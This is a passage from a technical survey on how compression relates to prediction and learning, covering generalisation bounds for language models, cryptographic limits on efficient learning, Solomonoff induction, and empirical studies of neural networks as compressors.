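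Producing this code could take impossibly long. If the teacher's and student's forecasts for a batch of text differ by 100 bits, the encoder must search about 2^100 candidate batches. Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without producing it, which takes only 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. They point out that a generalisation bound only requires the code to exist, so they can use the theorem in practice even when encoding would be infeasible. Decoding is fast, taking about as long as training the student.

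Zhu and colleagues compress only the change that further training makes to an existing model. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. They first trained a large set of adjustments without limiting its size. They then trained a much smaller set to imitate the resulting model, and rounded each number in that set to one of five values. The elaborate search doesn't weaken the guarantee, because only the length of the final adjustments enters the bound. The final set was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the original set and kept 84–97% of its accuracy.

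The training sets contained between about 439,000 and 2.5 million questions in each of four areas: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In each area, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's accuracy. Except in database queries, the part of the penalty due to description length was 7–8%. By the formula, this corresponds to several thousand bits, or about a kilobyte.

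The original model's weights, roughly 8 gigabytes at 16 bits each, don't count towards this total because they were fixed beforehand. Excluding them is legitimate only if the model hadn't already been trained on the same questions. Some of the training questions come from public collections older than Qwen3.5, so its developers might have trained it on them. In that case the base model, which serves as part of the code, would depend on the data, and memorised answers could raise the training accuracy without affecting the bound. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the distribution of questions changes and that they haven't tested larger models, but they don't discuss this limitation.

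### Comparison with a held-out test

A simpler way to estimate a model's error on new cases is to set some examples aside and test the finished model on them. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly, because the model is fixed before the test. With 10,000 examples set aside, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most 1.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many bits the model takes to describe. This is much tighter than the 6–11% in the experiments on Qwen3.5-4B.

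*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' answers, makes the same comparison. A held-out test gives the same guarantee to two sets of adjustments that make the same number of errors on it, even if one takes a thousand bits to describe and the other takes a million. The compression bound gives the shorter set a better guarantee. That difference isn't independent evidence that the shorter set generalises better, because the bound's formula includes description length.

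Even held-out test results need the Occam bound if someone uses them to choose among models. Suppose a company trains 1,000 models and picks the one with the lowest error on the 10,000 test examples. Because the company fixed its list of models before the test, 10 bits are enough to specify one, whatever its size. The bound then allows a gap of 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.2.

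## When a short rule exists but cannot be learned

The Occam bound limits the error of a short rule that fits the examples, but it provides no method for finding the rule. Suppose a function labels every input using a secret 128-bit key. The bound then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that any key that fits all of (128 ln 2 + ln 20)/0.01, or about 9,200, examples has an error of at most 1%. But if one-way functions exist, some functions of this kind produce labels that no efficient learner can predict on new inputs noticeably better than by guessing.

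### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function is a fast program that takes a secret key and an input and returns a label. If the key is random, no efficient algorithm can tell the labels from coin flips, even if it can get the label of any input.

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build such a function from any sound pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. The function's key is a 128-bit seed at the top of a binary tree. The generator turns it into 256 bits, and each half becomes the seed for one of two branches, which split in the same way. To label a 128-bit input, we follow its bits down the tree, left for 0 and right for 1, and take the first bit of the seed at the end. Computing a label takes 128 runs of the generator, even though the tree has 2^128 endpoints.

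Goldberg and colleagues give the standard proof that no efficient learner can predict these labels. Suppose a learner could label new random inputs correctly 51% of the time. We could use it to test whether a device returns the function's labels or coin flips. We ask the device to label some random inputs, train the learner on all but the last, and check its prediction for that one. If the labels come from the function, the prediction is right 51% of the time. If they are coin flips, it is right 50% of the time, unless the last input also appeared in training, which has a probability of about 2^−115 with 9,200 examples. The learner would therefore distinguish the function from coin flips, which contradicts the function's definition.

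The proof doesn't depend on the form of the learner's rule, so it also rules out a neural network that predicts the labels without recovering the key. The proof still holds if the learner chooses its own inputs, because the test can pass those inputs on to the device.

With unlimited time, we could find the key by trying every possible key and keeping the one that fits. A wrong key matches each label about half the time, so after 150 examples the chance that any of the 2^128 − 1 wrong keys still fits is about one in four million. (The Occam bound requires 9,200 examples because it also covers families in which some rules are wrong only slightly more than 1% of the time.) The examples therefore contain enough information to identify the key, but a computer that tried 10^18 keys per second would take about ten trillion years to try them all.

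### Learning to decrypt

Leslie Valiant pointed out in 1984, in the paper that introduced PAC learning, that an efficient learner for all efficiently computable rules would break pseudorandom functions. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that several simpler kinds of rules probably can't be learned efficiently either: Boolean formulas (expressions made of AND, OR and NOT), finite automata (machines with a limited number of internal states that read their input once) and threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which resemble simple neural networks. An efficient learner that predicted any of these slightly better than chance could break the RSA cryptosystem and factor a class of large numbers that cryptographers believe are hard to factor.

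Their proof uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can encrypt random bits to produce any number of ciphertexts labelled with the correct bit. These are training examples for the decryption rule, which is short because it only has to contain the private key. A learner that generalised from them to new ciphertexts could read other people's messages.

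RSA decryption raises the ciphertext to a secret power, which takes a long chain of multiplications and seems too complex for a small formula. Kearns and Valiant avoided this problem by adding the ciphertext's repeated squares to each example. Anyone can calculate these from the ciphertext, so they add no new information. The decryption rule then only has to select some of the squares and multiply them, which a small formula can do.

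Earlier hardness results, such as those of Leonard Pitt and Valiant, applied to learners that had to output a rule of a particular form. The results of Kearns and Valiant apply to learners that can output any efficient program.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, describes what a learner could achieve with no limit on time. It gives every program of l bits a weight of 2^−l, so shorter programs have more influence. To predict the next symbol of a sequence, we take all programs whose output matches the sequence so far and, for each possible symbol, add up the weights of the programs that output it next.

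The error bound follows from the weights. Suppose a program of s bits can simulate the random process that generates the sequence. That program has a weight of about 2^−s in the mixture, so the mixture gives every sequence at least about 2^−s times its true probability. Encoding the sequence with Solomonoff's forecasts therefore takes at most about s bits more than encoding it with the true probabilities, however long the sequence is.

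This excess is the sum of the excesses at each step. The average excess at a step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast, which is never negative. Over m symbols, the divergence therefore averages at most about s/m bits per symbol. By a standard inequality, the forecasts are within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of the steps once m reaches about s/(ε²δ). For a 1,000-bit program and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about a million symbols.

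We can apply this to the pseudorandom function by presenting the inputs in counting order, so that only the labels need predicting. If the function's code takes 10,000 bits and the key takes 128, a program of about 10,128 bits can print the labels. Fixing the key determines every label, so Solomonoff's forecasts encode them all in about 10,128 bits. Each time the forecast gives the correct label a probability of one half or less, the encoding grows by at least one bit. The predictor therefore makes at most about 10,128 mistakes over all 2^128 labels. If it is given the function's code and weights all keys equally, it makes at most 128.

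Solomonoff induction would therefore learn the function, but no program can carry it out exactly, because that would require knowing what every program eventually prints. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) note in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that Solomonoff recognised this problem and proposed limiting the programs' running time.

### The speed prior and the time-bounded universal distribution

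Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, gives slow programs less weight. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proposed a variant in 2016 in which a program of l bits that takes t steps has weight 2^(−l)/t. This equals 2^(−(l + log₂ t)), so the programs that determine the Levin complexity Kt have the most weight.

The speed prior predicts the pseudorandom function almost as well as Solomonoff induction. At 100 steps per bit of generator output, the first million labels take about 2^42 steps, so the program with the correct key loses only another 42 bits of weight. The speed prior therefore makes at most about 10,170 mistakes on these labels. But if pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient algorithm can predict the labels this accurately. The speed prior penalises the time needed to run a program but not the time needed to find it. Filan, Leike and Hutter also proved that no polynomial-time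 algorithm can compute either version of the prior.

The time-bounded universal distribution is easier to use in at least one respect. To sample from it, we toss t coins, run the results as a program on a universal machine for t steps, and take its output. If a program of s bits can simulate a source within the time limit, the tosses produce that program with probability about 2^−s, so Solomonoff's error bound still applies.

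Drawing a random string from this distribution takes only about t steps, but to predict, we need draws that begin with the sequence observed so far. We could keep drawing and discard those that don't match, but for the labels of the pseudorandom function we might need 2^10,128 attempts. In 1990, Impagliazzo and Levin made the claim about continuing sequences that appears in the section on finding patterns, but they left out most of the proof.

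Hirahara and Nanashima proved a version of this claim in 2023, assuming that one-way functions don't exist. The universal machine is a function from coin tosses to outputs, so under this assumption an efficient algorithm can take an observed sequence and choose nearly at random among the coin tosses that produce it. Running the machine on the chosen tosses gives a continuation with approximately the right probabilities.

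This takes time exponential in the sequence's depth, which is roughly K^t minus K, in bits. By Bennett's slow growth law, efficient processes rarely produce deep sequences unless their own programs are deep. The method is therefore efficient for most sources that a fixed short program picks at random, but it can fail for an unusually deep source. The converse also holds, so efficient average-case prediction of this kind is possible exactly when one-way functions don't exist.

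### Learning from a test for compressibility

For prediction, it is often enough to recognise compressible strings without finding the short programs that print them.

Suppose 20,000 inputs have labels that come either from the pseudorandom function or from coin flips. The function's labels add about 10,128 bits to the shortest fast description of the inputs, and coin flips add about 20,000. An algorithm that could estimate K^t to within a few thousand bits would distinguish the two. Yao's argument, from the section on finding patterns, turns this test into a predictor that is slightly better than chance at guessing the next label. Boosting, a standard technique, then combines many such weak predictors into an accurate one.

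Rahul Ilango, Bruno Loff and Igor Oliveira proved an exact version of this connection in 2020, as Goldberg and colleagues describe. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. Rules with small circuits can be learned efficiently from random examples with uniformly distributed inputs if and only if some efficient algorithm can tell labels from such a rule apart from coin flips. To turn a learner into such an algorithm, we hold back one example and check the learner's prediction, as in the proof about pseudorandom functions.

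In 2016, Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova showed how to turn a different kind of test into a learner. They assumed that an efficient algorithm can read a function's complete truth table (its value on every input) and distinguish all functions with small circuits from at least half of all functions. Their learner can obtain the label of any input it chooses, and it outputs a rule that is accurate on uniformly distributed inputs.

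The proof uses a generator that Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson designed for other purposes. It works as follows:

1. Take a random string z and a list of sets of positions in z, any two of which have few positions in common.
2. For each set, read the bits of z at those positions and apply the unknown function f to them.
3. Treat the resulting list of labels as the truth table of a new function. If f has a small circuit, so does the new function, so the test can distinguish this table from a random one.
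4. Use Yao's argument to turn the test into a predictor for the next entry in the table, given the earlier ones.

To predict f on a new input x, the learner places x at the positions of one set and keeps the rest of z fixed. This may also change the earlier entries, because their sets share some positions with that one. With 1,024 sets, any two share at most 10 positions, so each earlier entry depends on at most 10 bits of x and has at most 1,024 possible inputs. The learner has to choose its own inputs so that it can obtain the labels for all of these in advance, about a million in total.

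For general circuits, the required test can't exist if pseudorandom functions exist. But researchers had one for circuits with a fixed number of layers that can also count their inputs modulo a prime. Carmosino and colleagues used it to obtain a learner for those circuits without any unproven assumption. The learner takes slightly more than polynomial time, and according to Goldberg and colleagues, nobody has found another way to learn this class. It is still unknown whether random examples alone would be enough to learn it in less than exponential time.

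Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam showed in 2017 that, conversely, a learner provides a test, and they used this to speed up learning. For sufficiently expressive classes of circuits, if a learner that chooses its inputs is even slightly faster than asking for all 2^n labels, then another learner takes only about 2^(n^ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The faster learner runs the slow one on more complicated functions with far fewer input bits.

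### Predicting every efficiently generated sequence

The 2023 result allows a predictor to fail on unusually deep sources. In 2025, Hirahara and Nanashima removed this exception by making a stronger assumption. They assume that an efficient algorithm can take any string x of length n and any time limit t and return a number between K(x) and K^t(x), give or take a small multiple of log n. Under this assumption, a single algorithm running in time polynomial in t can predict sequences from every source that has an s-bit program and runs within t steps.

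The proof depends on a rule about describing a sequence in blocks. Under the assumption, describing the blocks one at a time, each with the help of the earlier ones, takes only slightly more bits in total than describing the whole sequence at once, with an excess of a few multiples of log t per block. If one-way functions exist, the rule can fail, as it does for file D followed by its seed.

The predictor gives the universal machine all completed blocks as an extra input, so the machine's output only has to match the part of the current block already seen. The whole sequence has a depth of at most about s bits, and by the rule about blocks, the depths of the blocks add up to little more than that. Most blocks in a long sequence are therefore shallow, and the predictor can continue them quickly.

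If the predictor knows the sequence's length in advance, it needs about s/(ε²δ) symbols, the same as Solomonoff induction. When ε and δ are both 0.1, that is about 1,000 symbols per bit of the source's program. The predictor's running time is then t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ. A version that runs in time polynomial in all the parameters needs about s × n² × ε^−6 × δ^−5 symbols of n bits each. With single-bit symbols and the same ε and δ, that is about 10^11 symbols per bit of the program. Hirahara and Nanashima also prove that even a predictor with unlimited time needs at least about s/ε² + s/δ symbols.

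Such estimates would mean that one-way functions don't exist, as would an efficient algorithm for MINKT, so the theorem is unlikely to provide a usable predictor. It still shows that estimating how far every string can be compressed is enough for universal prediction, even if nobody can find the short programs.

### Compressing a sequence one piece at a time

Another theorem in the 2025 paper needs no unproven assumption, because it applies to one source at a time. We divide a long binary sequence into short blocks and measure how briefly a fast program can describe each block, given all the earlier ones. (Strictly, the measure is the negative logarithm of the block's probability under the time-bounded universal distribution.) Hirahara and Nanashima say that a source has prequential compression if the average total exceeds the source's entropy by only a small fraction of the sequence's length.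 They prove that a source can be compressed in this way to any fixed accuracy if and only if an efficient algorithm can forecast its next bit to any fixed accuracy at nearly all positions.

To get a predictor from compression, we draw random continuations from the universal distribution, with the earlier blocks as an extra input, and discard those that don't match the current block so far. This is feasible because the blocks are short. For example, if we have seen ten bits of the current block, at least about one draw in 1,000 will match them, up to a constant factor.

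We can turn a predictor into a compressor by using its forecasts in an arithmetic code. A randomised predictor may give the encoder and decoder slightly different probabilities, which could cause decoding errors. The encoder therefore includes a small shift in the message. Both sides add this shift to each probability and round the result, so they almost always get the same numbers.

File D shows why the blocks have to be short. The generator's code and seed take 10,256 bits. If the blocks had 100,000 bits each, each one could be described by its own copy of this program, and the ten descriptions would total about 103,000 bits. File D would then appear highly compressible, although no efficient predictor can do noticeably better than chance on it. With 20-bit blocks, a description that contains the seed is longer than the block. Limiting block length makes it feasible to search for descriptions,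 so a predictor can use the short ones that exist.

Hirahara and Nanashima construct a family of predictors that succeeds on every source for which some efficient predictor does. They acknowledge that these predictors may be too slow to use in practice. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that the running time grows as the sequence's length raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the error. If that power is 10 at an error of 0.1, a million-bit sequence would take 10^60 steps. No one yet knows whether the equivalence holds for longer blocks and higher accuracy with a running time that grows more slowly.

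### Learning with simulators

The theorems about sequences concern predicting everything a source produces. A learner may only need to predict labels, and then it doesn't matter if the inputs are unpredictable. The Occam bound covers this case when the inputs are independent. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) replaces independence with the assumption that some efficient program can generate the inputs.

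In their setting, an unknown process produces a sequence of T inputs, which may depend on each other in any way. A fixed rule from a known class labels the inputs, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. The class must have a small VC dimension d, the measure introduced with sample compression. The learner can also call a routine that takes any set of examples and finds a rule in the class that fits them. Under these conditions, a single algorithm can learn to predict the labels for every process that generates inputs efficiently, with its share of wrong predictions approaching zero as T grows. Its running time is polynomial in T^d and the time needed to generate the inputs.

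The algorithm uses the time-bounded universal distribution as a simulator. It draws N complete input sequences from the simulator and makes at most about N^d calls to the fitting routine, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The true process has a program of s bits, so the simulator gives every sequence at least about 2^−s times its true probability, and the divergence between the true process and the simulator is at most about s bits. Voitovych and colleagues bound the number of mistakes in terms of this divergence.

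The bound is very weak for realistic processes. Its largest term is about s × T/log₂(1 + N/T). For a process with a 1,000-bit program (s = 1,000), this term falls below 10% of T only when log₂(1 + N/T) exceeds 10,000, ignoring constant factors, which requires about 2^10,000 samples. Voitovych and colleagues show that this trade-off between the number of samples and the quality of the simulator is essentially the best possible.

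A simulator that can continue a given sequence is much more powerful. With one, a learner makes at most about √(d × T × (1 + s)) more mistakes than the best rule in the class. For a VC dimension of 10, a million inputs and the same 1,000-bit process, that is about 100,000, or 10% of the inputs. The running time no longer has d in the exponent, and the labels don't have to follow a rule in the class exactly. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can continue sequences from the universal simulator. Voitovych and colleagues therefore build simulators for particular kinds of process, such as linear dynamical systems, in which each state is a fixed linear function of the previous one plus random noise.

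None of this makes the pseudorandom function learnable. Its 2^128 possible rules have a VC dimension of at most 128 and probably not much less, so T^d is far too large. The fitting routine would also have to find a key that matches the examples, which is the original problem.

### Which compression gives which prediction

The claim that compression implies prediction needs to specify what is efficient. A short, fast program for the data shows that a learner with unlimited time could predict them. An efficient learner can predict a source's next bits, to any fixed accuracy, exactly when short pieces of the source's output have nearly optimal fast descriptions given the earlier pieces.

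An efficient compressor for whole files can also predict labels if it compresses well enough. To forecast an input's label, we compress the input together with each possible label and give each label a weight of 2^−l, where l is the compressed length in bits. Goldberg and colleagues show that if the compressor uses a prefix code and comes within r bits of the joint entropy of the input and label on average, the forecast's average divergence from the true probabilities is at most r bits. This condition is demanding, because a compressor that wastes five bits on each input gives no guarantee about a one-bit label, even if it shrinks the file considerably.

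| What is available | What it makes possible | For which sources |
|---|---|---|
| A short program, with no time limit | Prediction with unlimited time | All that a program can simulate |
| A short, fast program | No guarantee of efficient prediction | Pseudorandom functions are a counterexample |
| An efficient compressor within r bits of the entropy | Efficient forecasts of labels, within r bits on average | Those that it compresses this well |
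| Fast, nearly optimal descriptions of short blocks, given earlier ones | Efficient next-bit forecasts of any fixed accuracy | Exactly those with this property |
| An efficient test for small circuits | Efficient learning with chosen inputs | Rules with such circuits, on uniformly distributed inputs |
| A short, fast program for the inputs, and a routine for fitting rules | Prediction of labels, with an error that slowly approaches zero | Rules from a class of small VC dimension |
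| Efficient estimates of K^t for every string | Efficient prediction | All efficiently generated ones, but only if one-way functions don't exist |

### Whether the counterexamples are artificial

One objection is that cryptographers design pseudorandom functions to be unpredictable, whereas no one designs natural data that way. We might therefore learn little about ordinary data by studying these functions.

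A random key is enough for the counterexample, so it doesn't need an adversary who studies the learner and picks the worst key. The 2023 theorem of Hirahara and Nanashima shows the same for sources. If one-way functions exist, some fixed short program that picks sources at random is enough to defeat every efficient predictor. Assuming that natural processes are efficient to simulate doesn't rule out the counterexample, because pseudorandom functions are efficient to simulate too.

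Other problems appear to be hard even though nobody designed them that way. One is learning parities with noise, where each input is a string of, say, 1,000 random bits, and the rule is a secret set of positions. The label is 1 if the input has an odd number of ones at those positions and 0 otherwise, except that 10% of the labels are flipped at random. The same problem arises in correcting errors in transmitted messages, so engineers would benefit from an efficient solution.

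Without noise, the rule is easy to learn. Each example is a linear equation about which positions belong to the set, and a computer can solve slightly more than 1,000 such equations by elimination within seconds. Elimination adds equations together, so with noise the errors accumulate. The sum of k equations is correct with probability 1/2 + 0.8^k/2, which for 50 equations is only 50.0007%.

The rule is still short, and the examples still determine it. A set of positions takes 1,000 bits to specify, so by the Occam bound, 35,000 examples limit the gap between training error and true error to 0.1 with 95% confidence. The correct set mislabels about 10% of the examples, while any wrong set mislabels about half of new ones. A learner that could try all 2^1,000 sets would therefore find the right one. The best known general method, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes time exponential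 in n/log n for n positions. For n = 1,000, that is on the order of 2^100 steps. A partly correct set doesn't help much, because the parity of a set that is wrong in even one position matches the label only half the time. Kearns proved that learners relying only on estimated averages over the data can't learn parities efficiently, even without noise.

This counters the claim that only cryptographic designs are hard to learn, but it doesn't show that hard cases are common. A rule that depends on the parity of 500 out of 1,000 positions would be unusual in most data. If the secret set has only three positions, a computer can try all of the about 166 million possibilities.

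Two-layer threshold circuits, a discrete version of small neural networks, are a less clear case. According to Goldberg and colleagues, no known algorithm for learning all such circuits of polynomial size is even slightly faster than asking for the label of every input. Finding a faster one would prove that some explicit problem has no small circuit of this type, which complexity theorists have been unable to show. So the lack of a faster algorithm may reflect how hard such results are to prove, and isn't strong evidence that these circuits are hard to learn in practice.

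Goldberg and colleagues also see no conflict between the hardness results and the success of machine learning. The theorems apply to learners that must succeed on every rule with a small circuit, and nobody has shown that the learners people use can do this.

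## What trained neural networks compress

Most learners in practical use are neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's weights to lower its loss. Some researchers say these networks succeed because training compresses the data and a large network approximates the ideal compressor.

### Sutskever's claim

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a well-known version of this argument in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023. He wanted to explain why training on unlabelled data, such as web text, helps with other tasks. Suppose X is a large collection of text and Y is the data for some task. A good compressor given both can use the patterns in X to shorten Y. The number of bits this saves over compressing them separately measures how much X and Y have in common.

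An ideal compressor would find the shortest program for X and Y together, so it would use everything in X that helps describe Y. No program can do this in general, and Sutskever proposed large neural networks as a limited substitute. A network's weights act as a program, and gradient descent searches for weights that work well.

The generator behind file D shows how far the substitute can fall short. Let X be file D and Y be the generator's next million bits. The ideal compressor needs about 10,256 bits for X and almost no additional bits for Y. If the generator is sound, an efficient learner that doesn't know the seed needs about a million bits for each, and seeing X doesn't help it compress Y.

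### Computation per prediction and computation in training

Unlike the ideal compressor, a trained network is subject to two limits on computation. The prediction budget is the computation available for each prediction, and the training budget is the computation available for finding the weights. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) contrasts the few seconds or minutes available for an answer with the months available for training.

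The prediction budget limits which rules a network can use. Fortnow notes that the largest models have only about a hundred layers, which limits how many steps they can carry out in sequence. They can do more by writing down intermediate results or by writing and running code, which could let them carry out any polynomial-time algorithm. But they still couldn't use the short program for the string x_n from the section on decompression, because it takes too long to run.

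The training budget limits which usable rules training can find. The seed of file D would easily fit in a network's weights, and the generator runs quickly, but no efficient training procedure can recover the seed from the file.

| File | A rule within the prediction budget | Would training on part of the file find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: 01 repeated | Alternate 0 and 1 | Yes |
| B: 10% ones | Give a one a probability of 10% | Yes |
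| C: digits of pi | Write and run a program for pi | Unlikely, unless the network already knows about pi |
| D: generator output | Run the generator on the seed | No, if the generator is sound |
| E: coin flips | Look up the stored bits | No, it could only memorise the bits it saw |

### Compressing text, images and speech

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested language models as compressors by using their predictions for arithmetic coding. The data were 1 GB each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The largest model, Chinchilla 70B, has 70 billion weights and was trained mainly on text. The researchers split the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes, and the models compressed each chunk independently.

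The table gives compressed sizes as a percentage of the original. The standard tools worked on whole files.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Images, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 70.7 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 58.5 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 61.9 |
| Network with 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
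| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech. The paper's abstract gives even better figures, 43.4% and 16.4%. Chinchilla did this by adapting to each piece as it went along, so its compression improved towards the end. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

The result reverses if we count the weights. At two bytes each they take 140 GB, so the compressed images and the model together are about 140 times as large as the original images. On text, Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points more than LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 950 GB of similar text before the extra saving matched the size of the weights. In experiments with smaller networks, Delétang and colleagues found a best network size for each amount of data, beyond which extra weights added more bits than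 they saved.

"Language Modeling Is Compression" also states that a model that compresses well generalises well. If the data are new to the model and the code length excludes the weights, this is true almost by definition, because the code length is then the model's prediction loss on new data. The Occam bound instead concerns the training data and counts the model's description. The results for images and speech are therefore good evidence that Chinchilla generalises, but they don't show that a short description is the reason. The result for text is weaker evidence, since Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

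### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, asked whether models that compress text better also do better on tests of ability. They tested 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of related text, such as Python code for programming, choosing the most recent available so that the models were less likely to have seen it. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode this text.

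The average benchmark score fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose, and a model's score typically differed from the line by about 3 percentage points. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area.

The correlation was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or common-sense scores with compression of code. For MMLU, a benchmark based largely on exams and textbooks, the correlation strengthened from −0.89 with web pages to −0.93 with textbooks. The scores therefore depend on how well a model predicts a particular kind of text rather than on a single general ability to compress.

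Huang and colleagues also left the Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics, because a statistical check suggested that their training data included benchmark questions. These models scored higher than their compression predicted. The study covers only base models, which have not been trained further to follow instructions.

Like the raw figures for Chinchilla, these measurements exclude the size of the weights. Both quantities in the correlation measure performance on new material, so the study shows that models which predict text better also answer questions better. Larger models with more training data tend to do well at both, so the correlation can't show that compression itself causes the higher scores.

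*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that earlier work treated code as another kind of natural language. It tested models on several programming languages and types of task, and found a logarithmic relationship between compression and scores instead of a linear one. On this account, the earlier straight line was only one end of a curve. The difference affects predictions of scores from compression, but better compression still goes with higher scores.

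### Writing short programs for data

A more direct way to compare a model with the ideal compressor is to show the model some data and ask for a short program that prints that data. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, tested models this way on 128-byte pieces of audio, text and human DNA. They also used artificial sequences, averaging 76 bytes, which they generated with short random programs. A program counted only if it printed the data exactly within five seconds, so the test concerns time-bounded complexity. The researchers compressed the models' Python programs with gzip before measuring their length.

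GPT-4o, the best of the general models with detailed results, produced a correct program for 36–84% of the natural sequences, depending on the type of data, and for 45% of the artificial ones. Even its correct programs were on average 33–94% longer than the gzip-compressed data. In a sample of correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, more than 95% of those for natural data simply contained the data. Only about 20% of those for artificial data did, so the models had found some of the patterns there.

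Yoran and colleagues also trained their own models on a million artificial sequences, each paired with the program that had generated it. The larger model, with 8 billion weights, wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new artificial sequences, and those programs were on average 44% shorter than gzip's output. It had learned to recover programs from one known source, but this skill hardly transferred to natural sequences of the same length as before, for which it wrote correct programs at most 0.1% of the time.

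The failures on artificial data show that these models missed short programs that exist. The failures on natural data are harder to interpret because nobody knows the shortest program for 128 bytes of recorded speech. It may be only slightly shorter than the bytes themselves, in which case a program that contains the data is close to the shortest possible.

The models in the test date from 2024. According to *The Case for Synthesized Data Compression* (2026), newer models can write complete compressors for particular datasets. On five kinds of data, their compressors offered better combinations of file size and decompression speed than existing ones. A computer could easily check each attempt by decompressing the result and comparing it with the original byte for byte. This is a large improvement in what models can find, but the compressors were compared with existing tools, not with the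 shortest program.

A stronger version of Sutskever's claim is that a language model's predictions resemble the weighted mixture of programs in Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects this claim. Its tests use a small class of rules over three symbols, such as repeating one symbol or a block of symbols, because a computer can calculate the exact mixture for such a class. In that mixture, the simplest rule has about 117,000 times the weight of the most complex one.

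That ratio corresponds to a difference of about 17 bits in program length, and switching programming languages can change the length by more than that. A model that doesn't match these weights could therefore still favour short programs in some other language, so a mismatch would be evidence against this particular mixture but not against every version of the claim.

### Preference for simple patterns

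Networks can be biased towards simple patterns without matching any exact mixture. Goldblum and colleagues report that language models were more likely to generate sequences of low complexity, even with random, untrained weights. They also report that networks designed for images could compress the labels in unrelated tables of data.

The result for random weights describes networks before training. This makes it more plausible that training will find a simple rule if one is reachable. But it doesn't make every short rule reachable. For example, a parity function is still hard to learn from noisy data, although its description is short.

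In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of neural networks during training. Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Researchers often study it with modular arithmetic, where a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a number such as 113. For 113, a table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, but the rule takes very few.

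DeMoss and colleagues estimated a network's complexity by simplifying its weights as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount, and compressing the result with an ordinary file compressor. The estimate rose while the network memorised its training examples and fell as it began to generalise.

This is evidence about rules that training actually found, as are the bounds for language models and the epiplexity measurements described earlier. It fits the idea that the network replaced something like a table with something like a rule. However, the estimate is an upper bound, and part of its fall could have come from the weights becoming easier for this particular method to compress. The tasks were also small and had short exact rules, so the same pattern may not appear when a network learns from web text.

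### Models of pseudorandom data

Fortnow's main theorem describes what an efficient model of pseudorandom data must look like. Suppose a model predicts the n-bit outputs of a sound generator at least as well as the fair-coin model, which gives every string a probability of 2^−n. Then the model is itself almost identical to the fair-coin model. The proof has four steps:

1. For any string, take the number of bits the model needs to encode it and subtract n. Call the result the excess, which can be negative.
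2. On the generator's outputs, the average excess is at most zero, because we assumed that the model does at least as well as the fair-coin model.
3. An efficient program can calculate the excess, so its average must be nearly the same on coin flips. Otherwise, the excess would provide a test that distinguishes the generator's outputs from coin flips.
4. On coin flips the average excess can't be negative, because no model beats the fair-coin model there. It therefore lies between zero and a negligible amount.

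The average excess on coin flips is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fair-coin model and the model in question, so the two models are nearly the same. The proof requires that the model never gives a string an extremely small probability. Fortnow argues that neural networks normally meet this condition because of the formula that turns their outputs into probabilities. Without this condition, a slightly weaker version of the result still holds.

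The epiplexity theorem shows that no efficient model saves many bits on such data. Fortnow's theorem adds that a model containing false patterns can't do as well as the fair-coin model. In his blog post *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), Fortnow compares a model that treats such data as random to people who treat a coin toss as random because the physics is too complicated to work out.

The theorem applies to every efficient model that meets its conditions, however someone found it, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. A network that has memorised a few outputs may predict other outputs worse than the fair-coin model does, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it.

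Fortnow also gives an example in which a good model exists but efficient training can't find it. Each data point pairs an encrypted block with the original block, and the same secret key is used throughout. If the key and the blocks have 128 bits each, a model that contains the key needs 128 bits to encode each pair, because it can decrypt the first block to get the second, while a model without the key needs about 256. Efficient training can't find the model with the key because doing so would break the cipher.

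### Small weights and short programs

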